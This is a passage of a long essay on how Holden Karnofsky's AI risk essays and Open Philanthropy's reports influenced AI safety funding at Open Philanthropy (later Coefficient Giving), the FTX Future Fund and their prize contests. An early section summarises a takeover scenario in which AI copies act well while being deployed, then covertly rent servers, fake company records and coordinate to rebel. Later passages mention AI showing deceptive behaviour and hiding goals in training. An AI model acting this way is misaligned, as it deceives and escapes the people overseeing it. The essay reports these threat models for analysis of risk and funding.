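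Most of this supports Carlsmith's third premise, that alignment is much harder than it looks. Cotra ends with questions that divide optimists from pessimists, and several roughly match his other premises. They include whether AI systems will have long-term goals at all, whether people would deploy dangerous ones, and whether different systems could keep each other in check. She says her own view is fairly unstable but gives significant weight to the pessimists' answers. She does not say how likely she thinks each answer is.

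### How AI could win

Karnofsky took up the subject himself in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wrote for people who accept that humans might misuse AI but find the idea of AI going to war with humanity comical. He set aside whether or why AI systems would attack, and asked only whether they could win.

Earlier writers had imagined a single superintelligent machine that invents new weapons or manipulates everyone it talks to. Karnofsky thinks that AI with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough, because there could be so much of it. He assumes, from Cotra's biological anchors, that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The computers used for training could then run it for:

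10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, over 100 times the size of the American armed forces. Karnofsky chose his inputs to fit AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036, and says Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher figure. Even 300 million copies would be an enormous workforce, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

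Karnofsky suggests that people might see no reason to switch the AI systems off, because the systems would behave well while companies spread them through the economy, and wait to rebel until they had a real chance of success. Meanwhile, they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or fake the records on a company's own machines. He doesn't think it would help for many companies and governments to have their own AI systems if those systems preferred to cooperate with one another.

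All this mainly concerns Carlsmith's fifth premise, and it shows at most that AI could take over, not that it probably would. Karnofsky says that anyone who accepts that AI could take over should be worried even before considering why it might form hostile goals. That is a fair reason to investigate, but it skips the premises that take up most of Carlsmith's report.

Karnofsky filled most of the gap in later essays, which he lists in a guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes. In one, he explains how trial-and-error training could produce systems that aim to disempower people. In another, he tells stories about well-meaning companies that release unsafe AI despite warning signs, and in a third he discusses why safety is so hard to measure. In the more hopeful *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he reuses Cotra's analogy but rejects the view that "we're doomed" if transformative AI comes soon.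 Together, the essays cover much of the same material as the six premises.

### What a donor could do with each

A donor can use Carlsmith's premises to identify what a grant is meant to change. If alignment research cut the probability of the third premise from 40% to 30%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. Better plans for responding to accidents would affect the fifth premise instead. Carlsmith deliberately did not address which projects could achieve these changes, so the donor needs another source for that. The estimate is easy to update, however. A donor who now considers the first two premises certain, and keeps the other four probabilities, gets about 10%.

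Other researchers can also test the premises separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches them in its appendix with narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training. Carlsmith concedes that his wording is too loose for a prediction market. Even so, most of the premises will have turned out true or false by 2070.

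Karnofsky's story would be much harder to disprove. If a security expert proved that AI systems couldn't secretly rent servers, Karnofsky could suggest another route. He says that the details are only examples and that his real concern is the size of a coordinated AI population. Only an actual conflict would settle whether such a population could win.

A donor who finds an AI takeover comical will put the fifth premise near zero, which brings the total near zero however high the other premises are. Karnofsky's essay is aimed at that reaction, and its story helps counter it in a way the premises alone can't. The story could also persuade too well, because a vivid account of how something might happen tends to make it feel likely, and he gives no number to correct that impression.

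A funder who quotes odds of AI catastrophe therefore probably didn't get them from these essays. In 2022, for instance, Nick Beckstead of the FTX Future Fund cited the premises of Carlsmith's report and thought the resulting probability was perhaps somewhat low. But Beckstead had guided Carlsmith's work on the report, so he would have known the argument without reading the essays.

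## Open Philanthropy and its main donors

The essays could have changed few minds at Open Philanthropy, because Karnofsky already ran its AI grantmaking and his colleagues had written the reports the essays drew on. Open Philanthropy's AI spending has grown from roughly $60 million in 2021 to over $1 billion in 2026, but the people responsible for the increase mostly attribute it to what AI systems can now do.

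### The years before the essays

Open Philanthropy began supporting AI safety in 2015, when there was very little to fund and its staff couldn't tell which policies would help. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, quote a colleague who still wondered in 2020 whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the danger or favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. So Open Philanthropy paid for academic research, policy institutes and training for people entering the field, and it let grantees who disagreed with one another try different approaches.

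Karnofsky made the case for a bigger programme in 2016, in essays including one on the "philanthropic opportunity" in AI risk. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, quotes Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In August 2021, after the work on timelines, Karnofsky's estimate for the same date was "more than 10%". The research doesn't seem to have changed the near-term figure that the team had concentrated on, though it gave him much better reasons for it.

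Karnofsky had been slow to accept the argument himself. In a published conversation in 2014, he said that he could see how to do good in Africa but not how to influence the far future. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked him what had changed. Karnofsky attributed more than half of the change to thinking about the problem for longer and learning what people could do about it, and nearly half to progress in deep learning. He didn't name any particular report.

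The most controversial early grant was $30 million to OpenAI. Patel's episode notes date it to 2016, though Open Philanthropy announced it in March 2017. Karnofsky told critics on the Effective Altruism Forum that the grant was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and that he didn't think it was ever crucial. He accepted that a company building ever larger models poses big risks to the world, and thought even the products OpenAI had released by then added to those risks through hype and acceleration.

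Open Philanthropy made this grant more than three years before Cotra shared her draft on timelines. It was presumably one of the very large decisions that Karnofsky later said were based on unwritten beliefs.

### AI spending from 2015 to 2026

The figures measure different things in different years, so the table shows the general trend more reliably than any single change.

| Year | AI grants | What the figure counts | Events |
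|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3m | Trend value | Open Philanthropy starts funding AI safety |
| 2016 | $12m | Trend value | Karnofsky's essays on AI philanthropy |
| 2017 | $22m | Trend value | Grant to OpenAI |
| 2018 | $31m | Trend value | Open Philanthropy holds more money in reserve |
| 2019 | $40m | Trend value | OpenAI announces its language model GPT-2 |
| 2020 | $50m | Trend value | First reports on timelines and growth |
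| 2021 | $59m | Trend value | "Most Important Century" essays, July to September |
| 2022 | – | No AI total in the annual review | FTX collapses and OpenAI releases ChatGPT, both in November |
| 2023 | $46m | AI safety grants in the public database | Karnofsky goes on leave to work on AI safety |
| 2024 | $168m | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Serious work with outside donors begins |
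| 2025 | $351m | Same as 2024 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | over $1bn expected | Same as 2024 | |

The values up to 2021 lie on a straight line that Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted to the annual totals in the grants database, adjusted to 2020 prices. They are calculated from his slope of about $9.3 million a year and his forecast for 2025. Their average, about $31 million a year, matches that of the actual totals, but individual years could be far from the line, which accounts for only 42% of the variation between years. One reason is that Open Philanthropy often commits several years of money at once. The OpenAI grant alone was larger than the line's value for 2017.

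The last three figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. They include fieldbuilding, such as training programmes for new researchers, so the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 probably comes mostly from a change of definition, but the growth after that is real. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is slightly more than it gave for all technical safety research in 2025.

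Much of Open Philanthropy's total giving goes to global health. Karnofsky put the total at over $200 million in 2020, and it passed $400 million in 2021, $650 million in 2022, $750 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2025. In 2021, Karnofsky and Berger announced $300 million for charities that GiveWell recommends. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that about 70% of all funding through 2022 went to health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist work, which covers pandemics as well as AI. AI's share has since grown to about a third of the total in 2025, and it should reach about half of the roughly $2 billion expected in 2026.

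The growth in grants that best fits an effect of the essays came before ChatGPT. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that grants across all catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who made them only doubled. But the essays appeared more than halfway through that period, and Berger gives other explanations. Organisations working on these risks had matured enough to use more money, and large promises from FTX made funds look plentiful, so Open Philanthropy lowered its standards. During that period it helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, with a grant that Berger says would no longer qualify.

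In July 2022, almost a year after the series ended, outsiders didn't expect a surge in AI grants. Grilo's trend pointed to $105 million in 2025, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted about $70 million. Both were far too low, even allowing for the broader definition behind the $351 million. So if the essays had already changed Open Philanthropy's course by then, the change didn't yet show in the grants database or the forecasts.

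### FTX, the stock market and ChatGPT

In late 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff began reconsidering how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks. The assets available to the organization had fallen by about half that year, largely because Meta's share price had dropped. FTX's Future Fund, another large funder of work on catastrophic risks, had just collapsed. The staff eventually proposed roughly doubling spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided they could find good enough grants.

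Berger explains how each event affected the decision. For FTX, the staff assumed that the benefits of funding a field are logarithmic. The good done by the next dollar is then proportional to:

1 ÷ total funding for the field

When the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its forecast of all future funding to reduce catastrophic risks by more than half, because it had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. If total funding halves, the next dollar does twice as much good, so Open Philanthropy's own next dollar in that field looked more than twice as valuable.

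The fall in assets also favoured grants on catastrophic risks, because health grants vary less in value. For example, health grants might do between 9 and 11 units of good per dollar, and catastrophic risk grants between 1 and 100. If a funder with less money then raised its minimum from 9 to 12, it would drop every health grant but keep many of the catastrophic risk grants.

These two reasons would have applied even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had changed their mind about AI. The third reason, ChatGPT, had mixed effects. Public attention made AI risk less neglected, though other donors still gave little. It also made progress on reducing the risk easier, since governments were drafting laws and setting up AI safety institutes. Some of Berger's colleagues had already expected such breakthroughs, but Berger came to expect AI to transform the world more than he had previously thought.

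ChatGPT's release is a strong alternative explanation to the essays for the growth since 2023, but it can't explain the growth before that. FTX collapsed the same month ChatGPT came out, so their effects are hard to separate from each other, and even harder to separate from the effects of essays published the year before.

Grant dates also don't reliably show when people changed their minds. Grants for catastrophic risks barely rose in 2023, and in 2024 Open Philanthropy committed only about $50 million to technical safety research. Berger thinks that was too slow. He blames the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointing results from earlier grants, and says his team was slow to see that better AI systems were making safety research more productive. A call for proposals in early 2025 then helped raise the total to $157 million.

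This fits Cotra's complaint from 2022 that a shortage of grantmakers, not of conviction, was limiting spending on AI risk. Convincing the remaining sceptics wouldn't have fixed that, but the essays could have helped by attracting people to the field. Berger estimates that the set of grants worth making on catastrophic risks had been growing by about 50% a year, as more people worked on those risks. Since Open Philanthropy's leaders already agreed with the essays, attracting people is the most plausible way for the essays to have increased its spending.

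### What Berger, Moskovitz and Tuna say

Berger's account is particularly useful because he was initially sceptical and had read the essays in draft. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that he was glad his colleagues worked on AI but doubted it was as important or as tractable as they thought. He began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. By March 2026, he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he had been.

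So Berger knew the argument well in 2021, and he says several more years of progress in AI changed his expectations. People aren't very reliable about what changed their minds, and the essays may have prepared him to see each new model as part of a trend. He doesn't mention the essays in the letter, but he does say that he personally benefited from the work of Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, who all left in 2025. That is the closest he comes to crediting the reports, and he adds that a good theoretical paper is a long way from a plan for spending money.

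Berger also gives a more modest argument for the early grants than Karnofsky gave in the essays. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) quotes him describing AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" that deserved attention for that reason. A funder could have accepted this argument in 2015 without sharing Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance of PASTA this century.

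Moskovitz's account is similar to Berger's. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he says he had invested in AI since 2012 but dismissed the risk as science fiction. He assumed developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and turn it off if anything went wrong, but he says the first thing they did was connect it to the internet.

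He also thought that language models would never scale, and still did around the time of GPT-2 in 2019. He later reviewed statements like this and found he had been "totally wrong". He now expects powerful AI soon, and says this is partly why he stepped down as chief executive of his software company, Asana, in 2025.

If Moskovitz has the dates right, he and Tuna funded AI safety for about four years while he still doubted that these systems would amount to much. He must have relied heavily on other people's judgement then. He says he changed his mind as he watched AI develop over the past five years. The essays came out during that time, so they may have contributed, but he doesn't credit them or the reports.

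Tuna's reasons are harder to establish. Berger says she was closely involved from the beginning, when getting a grant approved meant emailing her, and was more engaged again by 2024. He doesn't say what she thinks about AI. Her views matter because Open Philanthropy only recommends grants, and she and Moskovitz decide how their money is spent. After Berger became sole chief executive in 2023, some decisions that staff had recently made alone began to reflect the couple's views again.

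The latest increase has a similar explanation. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grants attributes her shorter timelines to rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI that writes software, the leading companies' revenue and her own daily use of their products. She also wants to build up the field before an expected wave of new donations.

### When Open Philanthropy began to court other donors

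A few months before the series began, Karnofsky wrote that reaching out to other donors would remain "a relatively low priority" for Open Philanthropy as a whole. Its staff advised major donors who approached them. They also worked with other donors in fields where they had found more good grants than they could afford, especially criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. A wealthy reader convinced by the essays would probably have had to contact the organisation first.

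This changed in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Good Ventures was close to spending at the rate its founders wanted, so Open Philanthropy had more time to help other donors. Its first pooled fund raised $104 million to fight lead poisoning. Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year. Those donors provided over $200 million in 2025, and the team working with them grew from two people to ten. The new name, Coefficient Giving, partly reflects this change.

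Grants made with other donors' money are mostly missing from the public database, so a count of AI grants based on it tends to be too low.

In October 2025, four years after the essays, Coefficient Giving appealed directly to new AI donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It opens with AI systems that outperform human experts at virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens, and that show signs of deceptive behaviour. Karnofsky had begun his series with the settlement of the galaxy, and in 2021 he had no comparable test results to show donors. By 2025, fundraisers could use such results to make much of the case without asking donors to consider the next billion years.

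### Karnofsky's authority and his conflict of interest

When the essays appeared in 2021, Karnofsky oversaw what was probably the world's largest AI safety budget. Anyone who wanted a grant had a good reason to learn how he thought, whether or not they found him convincing. His position also gave potential critics a reason to keep quiet, which was a problem for a series meant partly to attract criticism. If a charity later described its work in Karnofsky's terms, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether he had persuaded its staff or they were using his terms to help raise money.

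The same worry came up on a larger scale after ChatGPT, when some people suggested that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the AI policy debate. Berger welcomes the scrutiny and says he would like more funders to join. He also points out that grantees disagree profoundly. Researchers at one grantee found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while researchers at another, the think tank RAND, found that current models didn't increase the risk of a biological attack. This is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy doesn't dictate conclusions, but it doesn't address the influence a funder can have by choosing which questions people study.

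A more specific problem is that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which was founded the year he published the essays. She previously worked at OpenAI, where he once sat on the board. Convincing readers that AI will transform the world could help Anthropic find investors, and convincing them that AI is dangerous could also help the company because it has a reputation for caution.

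In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky has said that his wife pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge isn't legally binding. She has made no such pledge for her OpenAI shares. He won't say how much she owns. He often mentioned the conflict of interest on Cold Takes, and when he began working on safety standards, he opened meetings by explaining it to anyone who might not know. After publishing one post, he added that she owned significant equity in Anthropic, which he had expected readers to assume. He also added that she owned OpenAI shares, which he said he should have included from the start.

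Karnofsky accepts that his conflict of interest may affect his views. But he objects when people infer from his marriage that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular question, because he knows of cases where that inference was wrong. The series gives his objection some support, since it warns against overrating competition, a message that does little to promote a new AI company. The conflict is a better reason to be wary of his judgements about particular companies than of his summaries of the reports, which readers can compare with the originals.

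Like Karnofsky, Moskovitz has ties to Anthropic. He told Stratechery that he attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer and doesn't feel he has resolved the tension between supporting safety research and helping to build dangerous systems. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and asked Berger about the impression that it is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger said that it definitely isn't, and that it doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI that others do.

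## The FTX Future Fund

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote the reports, so its grants can't show how the essays affected an outside funder. The FTX Future Fund looks like a better test because it had a different donor and opened in February 2022, five months after the series ended. That September its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, published the probabilities behind the fund's interest in AI and named the texts he had used. This is probably the clearest record any funder has left of what shaped its view.

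### A fund that lasted nine months

The fund's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At its launch, the Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and thought it could give up to $1 billion if it found enough good projects. Its other staff included MacAskill and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its first open call drew about 1,700 applications. FTX collapsed in November and the whole team resigned. By then they had granted around $100 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page.

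The fund supported areas including AI, pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers, and its staff disagreed about which mattered most. DeepLearning.AI's *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the money earmarked for AI safety at $30 million, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center. That is about half of what Open Philanthropy typically gave to AI each year at the time. The article lists $500 million for Anthropic separately from the fund's grants.

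Some of the largest grants went to organisations close to the fund's leaders. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, a group with ties to MacAskill and Beckstead.

### The AI Worldview Prize

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for essays that changed the fund's mind about AI. He thought others had not examined the fund's assumptions enough. He strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: the fund was wasting its time on "a misguided sideshow", it needed to focus on AI even more, or it was right about AI in general but working on the wrong parts of the problem. He said the answer would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

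The main prizes depended on three probabilities:

| Question | Beckstead's odds | Change that would win $500,000 | Change that would win $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through loss of control, if someone develops AGI by 2070 | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | None offered |

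For the prize, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that would transform the world as much as programs able to do any person's job for $25 an hour or less would. Beckstead thought Karnofsky's PASTA would probably count. "Catastrophe" covered extinction and any other drastic loss of humanity's future potential. According to a footnote, the odds were Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of his team or its funders.

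Without moving any of the numbers that far, an entrant could still win $200,000 for a new "canonical reference" on one of the questions or for the best critique of the fund's position. The fund also guaranteed at least six smaller prizes, worth $195,000 in total. To check its own judgement, it asked Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters, who could award prizes the fund had refused.

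Beckstead also wanted to test a claim he had often heard, that AI risk is a silly idea and any expert could explain why, but experts don't think it's worth their time. Karnofsky had hoped that publicity would get such experts to explain their objections, and the fund tried paying them to do so.

### Which texts produced the odds

In the announcement, Beckstead recommends the essays to anyone who wants to read more about losing control of AI, or about a few people using it to gain enormous power, and he puts them ahead of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report. He also includes them among five past works that would have won the canonical reference prize, along with Bostrom's book, a 2008 work by Yudkowsky, and the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith.

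That prize was for "significant original analysis", although Karnofsky claimed almost no originality for the series. Beckstead adds that all five works are lengthy and that he would prefer something brief and persuasive, so even the popular version was too long for him. Only Karnofsky also appears on the list of critics who might have won, for a piece from 2012.

Beckstead relies much less on the essays when he explains his own numbers. He starts from the belief that computers will eventually be able to do whatever brains do, and cites Carlsmith's report on the brain. He then says that any reasonable prior gives AGI a fair chance within 20 years, and cites Davidson's figure of 8% by 2036 as the best version of that argument. But he says he has "believed this for a long time" in both cases, so the reports may have given him a good reference for views he already held.

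He spreads his odds for how much computation AGI would need evenly over the powers of ten, from what the brain uses to a few powers of ten below what evolution used. If that means 10²⁴ to 10³⁸ FLOP, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about seven percentage points to the chance that there is enough for AGI. He says Cotra reached a similar conclusion after studying the question much more deeply. Deep learning impressed him enough that he did not rule out AGI within five or ten years, but no argument for such early dates had persuaded him to move far from these models.

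Beckstead describes the result as a chance per year that falls steadily and is half as large in 2100 as in 2022. This is enough to reconstruct his forecast. For the total to reach 60%, the chance has to start at about 1.04% a year and end at about 0.52%. Over the 20 years to 2043 it averages about 0.97%:

20.3 × 0.97% ≈ 20%

That matches his table. The same curve gives about 13% by 2036 and 34% by 2060, and doesn't pass 50% until the early 2080s. Karnofsky's essay gave a 50% chance by 2060, and Cotra's model, from the best-known report, reached 50% in the early 2050s. So Beckstead can't simply have adopted Karnofsky's forecast or Cotra's. He cites the reports for parts of the argument and combines those parts himself.

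He mentions Karnofsky only after going through these considerations, recommending one piece because it "brings a lot of this work—and other work—together". He says he cites Open Philanthropy so heavily because its reports are good and he knows them well.

### Carlsmith's 5% and Beckstead's 15%

For the chance of catastrophe, Beckstead relies on Carlsmith's report, though he thinks its total a little low. Carlsmith's 5% includes the possibility that nobody can build the relevant AI by 2070, while Beckstead assumes that somebody has built it. Dividing by Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise makes the two roughly comparable:

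5% ÷ 65% ≈ 8%

This is about half of Beckstead's 15% and just above the lower prize threshold of 7%, so an entrant who persuaded him to adopt Carlsmith's published figures would have narrowly missed the $500,000. But Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10% that May. One commenter on the announcement did the same division with the new figure and got more than 15%, roughly Beckstead's existing estimate.

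The definitions differ enough to explain some of the original gap. Carlsmith's first premise is only that developers could build such systems at an affordable price, whereas Beckstead's question assumes that they have. Carlsmith's second premise is that there will be an incentive to build them, and also dividing by the 80% he gives it raises his figure to about 10%. Carlsmith counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070, whereas Beckstead's deadline applies to the development of AGI, so only Beckstead would count a system built in 2065 that takes over in 2085. They also define the systems slightly differently, Carlsmith by their abilities and planning, and Beckstead mostly by their effect on the world.

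Beckstead's and Carlsmith's overall views were closer than their headline figures suggest. Beckstead's curve implies about a 41% chance of AGI by 2070, and 15% of that is about 6%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. Beckstead expected AGI later than Carlsmith did but thought it more dangerous.

### How independent was the fund?

The essays Beckstead recommended summarised work he had contributed to, so he wasn't an outsider they could have converted. He had guided Carlsmith's report while working at Open Philanthropy. In the acknowledgements on Cold Takes, Karnofsky credits much of the series to in-depth analyses by the worldview investigations team and lists Beckstead as a member. Aschenbrenner had reviewed Davidson's growth report, and MacAskill had already published sceptical views of claims like Karnofsky's.

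Bankman-Fried's interest had other sources. He had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away, an idea popular among effective altruists. Fortune (2022) traces the fund's focus on AI safety to effective altruism, a movement that ranks threats to humanity's survival above other problems and hopes AI could help solve many of the rest.

So the fund isn't a second, independent case of a funder persuaded by the reports or the essays. It does show a well-informed grantmaker using the reports to defend particular numbers and giving newcomers the essays to explain why those numbers mattered. The essays may have influenced applicants, or colleagues who knew less than he did, but the announcement has no evidence either way.

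### Objections to the prize

Several people who thought the fund's odds were too low said they didn't know how to change Beckstead's mind. They assumed he had read the same arguments they had, so they thought the disagreement must come from some belief he hadn't stated. He replied that they could explain which of Carlsmith's probabilities were wrong, or propose different premises with their own probabilities. An essay would have been hard to dispute this way because it has no list of probabilities.

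A more serious complaint was that experts had already criticised the reports without changing anyone's mind. One commenter went through the reviews that Open Philanthropy had commissioned and counted all three reviews of Davidson's report on priors as strongly negative. Of the three academic economists who reviewed the final version of his growth report, Ben Jones thought growth of 30% a year "very unlikely", Dietrich Vollrath put the chance at about zero, and Paul Gaggl accepted that it could happen but doubted that it would last. The commenter asked why none of this had changed the fund's view, since outside experts were unlikely to spend weeks on an entry if earlier criticism had made no difference.

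Davidson answered that he had published a response to every review. He said the reviewers of the priors report mostly objected to its precision, or to its use of a single probability, rather than to the estimate being too high. He seems to be right about that report. Asking for a range instead of 8% gives a funder no reason to spend less. But Davidson conceded that Jones and Vollrath gave explosive growth much lower odds than he did, and he still disagreed with them. The fund's description of AI cited his growth report, so the commenter had a point here.

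Others objected that the large prizes depended only on the three probabilities. Beckstead had said that the fund might be focusing on the wrong parts of the problem, but nobody could win a large prize by showing this. Michael Dickens, a commenter, pointed out that lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from 15% to 1.5% would be very hard to justify. It would probably be easier to show that solving the problem costs ten times as much as the fund thought, which would reduce the value of its grants by the same factor. Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment and that he had wanted to start with something easy to explain and judge.

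Beckstead published probabilities for the danger from AI but didn't estimate how much funding could reduce it, so the prize doesn't fully explain why the fund supported AI work.

The thresholds were easier to defend. Some commenters wanted the fund to pay for small changes of opinion too. Another replied with the example of a funder that splits its money equally between preparing for early AI and for late AI. If the funder becomes slightly more confident that AI will come early, it moves a little money, and each dollar it moves does only a little more good than before. A change of opinion ten times as large moves ten times as much money, and the gain from each dollar moved is also about ten times as large, so the change is worth roughly a hundred times as much. The calculation assumes that each extra dollar spent on either does less good than the last.

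Commenters also thought three months was too little time to write an entry for anyone who didn't already have an argument in mind, and that the fund should promise to read every entry, which it had declined to do. One thought the reading list would put outsiders off, because PASTA is a silly-sounding acronym and Cotra's report is extremely long and spread over several Google Docs. On this view, both the essays and the reports were off-putting because they came from a small community with its own way of writing.

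The superforecasters might have given outsiders a fairer hearing, but their estimates might already have been too low for a sceptical essay to change much. The estimates superforecasters later gave for Carlsmith's argument imply a risk of little more than 1% even once the AI is possible. If the fund's panel had held similar views, its members would already have been below the 3% threshold at which an essay could win $1.5 million.

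The fund never judged the contest. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. People had already posted entries arguing both sides. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* tag includes "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon" and Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case".

### Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest

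That November, Open Philanthropy (2022) announced its own contest, partly so that this work wouldn't go to waste. It kept two of the three questions, the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, and accepted anything published since the day Beckstead announced his prize. The prizes totaled $225,000, less than half of one of the fund's $500,000 prizes.

The new rules dealt with some of the earlier complaints. A screening panel would look at every entry, and an essay could win by clarifying a concept or identifying useful further research, even if it changed nobody's estimate. But the judges all worked for Open Philanthropy, which kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one judge.

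Open Philanthropy's contest rules also give the range of the judges' own odds before they read the entries. For AGI by 2043, the odds ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same figures at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for an argument that moved its own estimate that far. For catastrophe, they ran from about 5% to about 50%, a wider range than the one between the fund's thresholds. The judges all worked for Open Philanthropy, and according to the rules, its published work on AI broadly represented their views, but the reports and essays hadn't led them to agree on the odds.

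David Thorstad, the philosopher who had given Carlsmith's argument the lowest odds of any reviewer, asked for a broader panel. He argued that groups of like-minded people who choose their own members are especially prone to groupthink, and that a contest they judge themselves will probably confirm what they already believe. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the worry about groupthink. He said his team had considered outside judges but decided against them because the aim was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to say what had changed it. He was also working on another project with people who disagreed about AI risk, to find out exactly where they differed.

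The contest received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners:

| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AGI in the next 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outrun attempts to control them |
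| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that hides its real goals in training is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Odds of an AI takeover based on comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe from causing an existential catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each input affects forecasts of AI risk |

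Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse every argument in these essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen others. He also awarded $75,000, more than any entrant received, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament. He called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI, though nobody had entered them in the contest.

When a reader asked how much the winners had changed that view, Schukraft said he wouldn't interpret them as moving the judges "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, since the contest had been looking for challenges. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the judges' odds from after the contest, so his reply is the best available evidence of the contest's effect. Meanwhile, for the reasons Berger gives, the organisation was preparing to spend more on catastrophic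 risks, though most of the winning essays would suggest spending less.

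## Readers: the audience, a survey and experiments

Most of the people who ran Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund knew the argument before Karnofsky published it. If the essays changed minds, the change should be easier to see among people outside these organisations. The evidence about outsiders is patchy and consists of some long interviews, a survey about careers, and a few experiments on whether arguments about AI risk persuade people. In one experiment, the organisers asked a group of sceptics to read the series itself.

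### Interviews and podcasts

Karnofsky discussed every part of the series on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but he was speaking to a friendly audience. He told Wiblin that its listeners already liked asking how to do even more good. He compared his own path from malaria nets to digital people to developing a taste for jazz. Newcomers enjoy Louis Armstrong, but the favourites of lifelong fans may sound to them like someone "screeching into a horn". The series must sound similar to a donor who came for the malaria nets, and some of those donors will prefer to keep funding nets.

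He also mentioned the idea that even a 0.1% chance of this being the most important century might justify much of what Open Philanthropy does. He wasn't sure it would, and said the team did this work because they thought the chance was high.

A broader public heard about the essays on 5 October 2021, a few weeks after the series ended, when the New York Times released *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021). In the episode, "How to Do the Most Good", Klein began with GiveWell, whose staff estimated that spending $3,000 to $5,000 on malaria prevention could save a life. He and Karnofsky then discussed riskier giving, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for better crops in Mexico, and left the predictions about the future for the end.

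Klein was the kind of listener a fundraiser would hope for, since he had followed effective altruism for years and given a lot of his own money through GiveWell. Even so, he warned his audience that the episode would go to "some very strange places" and admitted he had "a lot of trouble believing" the wilder predictions. He recommended them mainly as a way to see the present more clearly, which is a stronger reason to listen to the podcast than to fund alignment research. But he also praised taking several views of the future seriously, in actions as well as in thought, and a donor who does that could give something to AI safety without being convinced by the predictions.

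The argument kept circulating through Karnofsky's appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and an animated video version of the series. In August 2025, Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking released an episode called "The most important century", with notes that refer listeners to Cold Takes.

The number of people who heard or watched any of this is unclear. The web page for Greenberg's episode, for example, gives no listening figures. A download count would also include people who stopped partway through.

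### What brought people into the field

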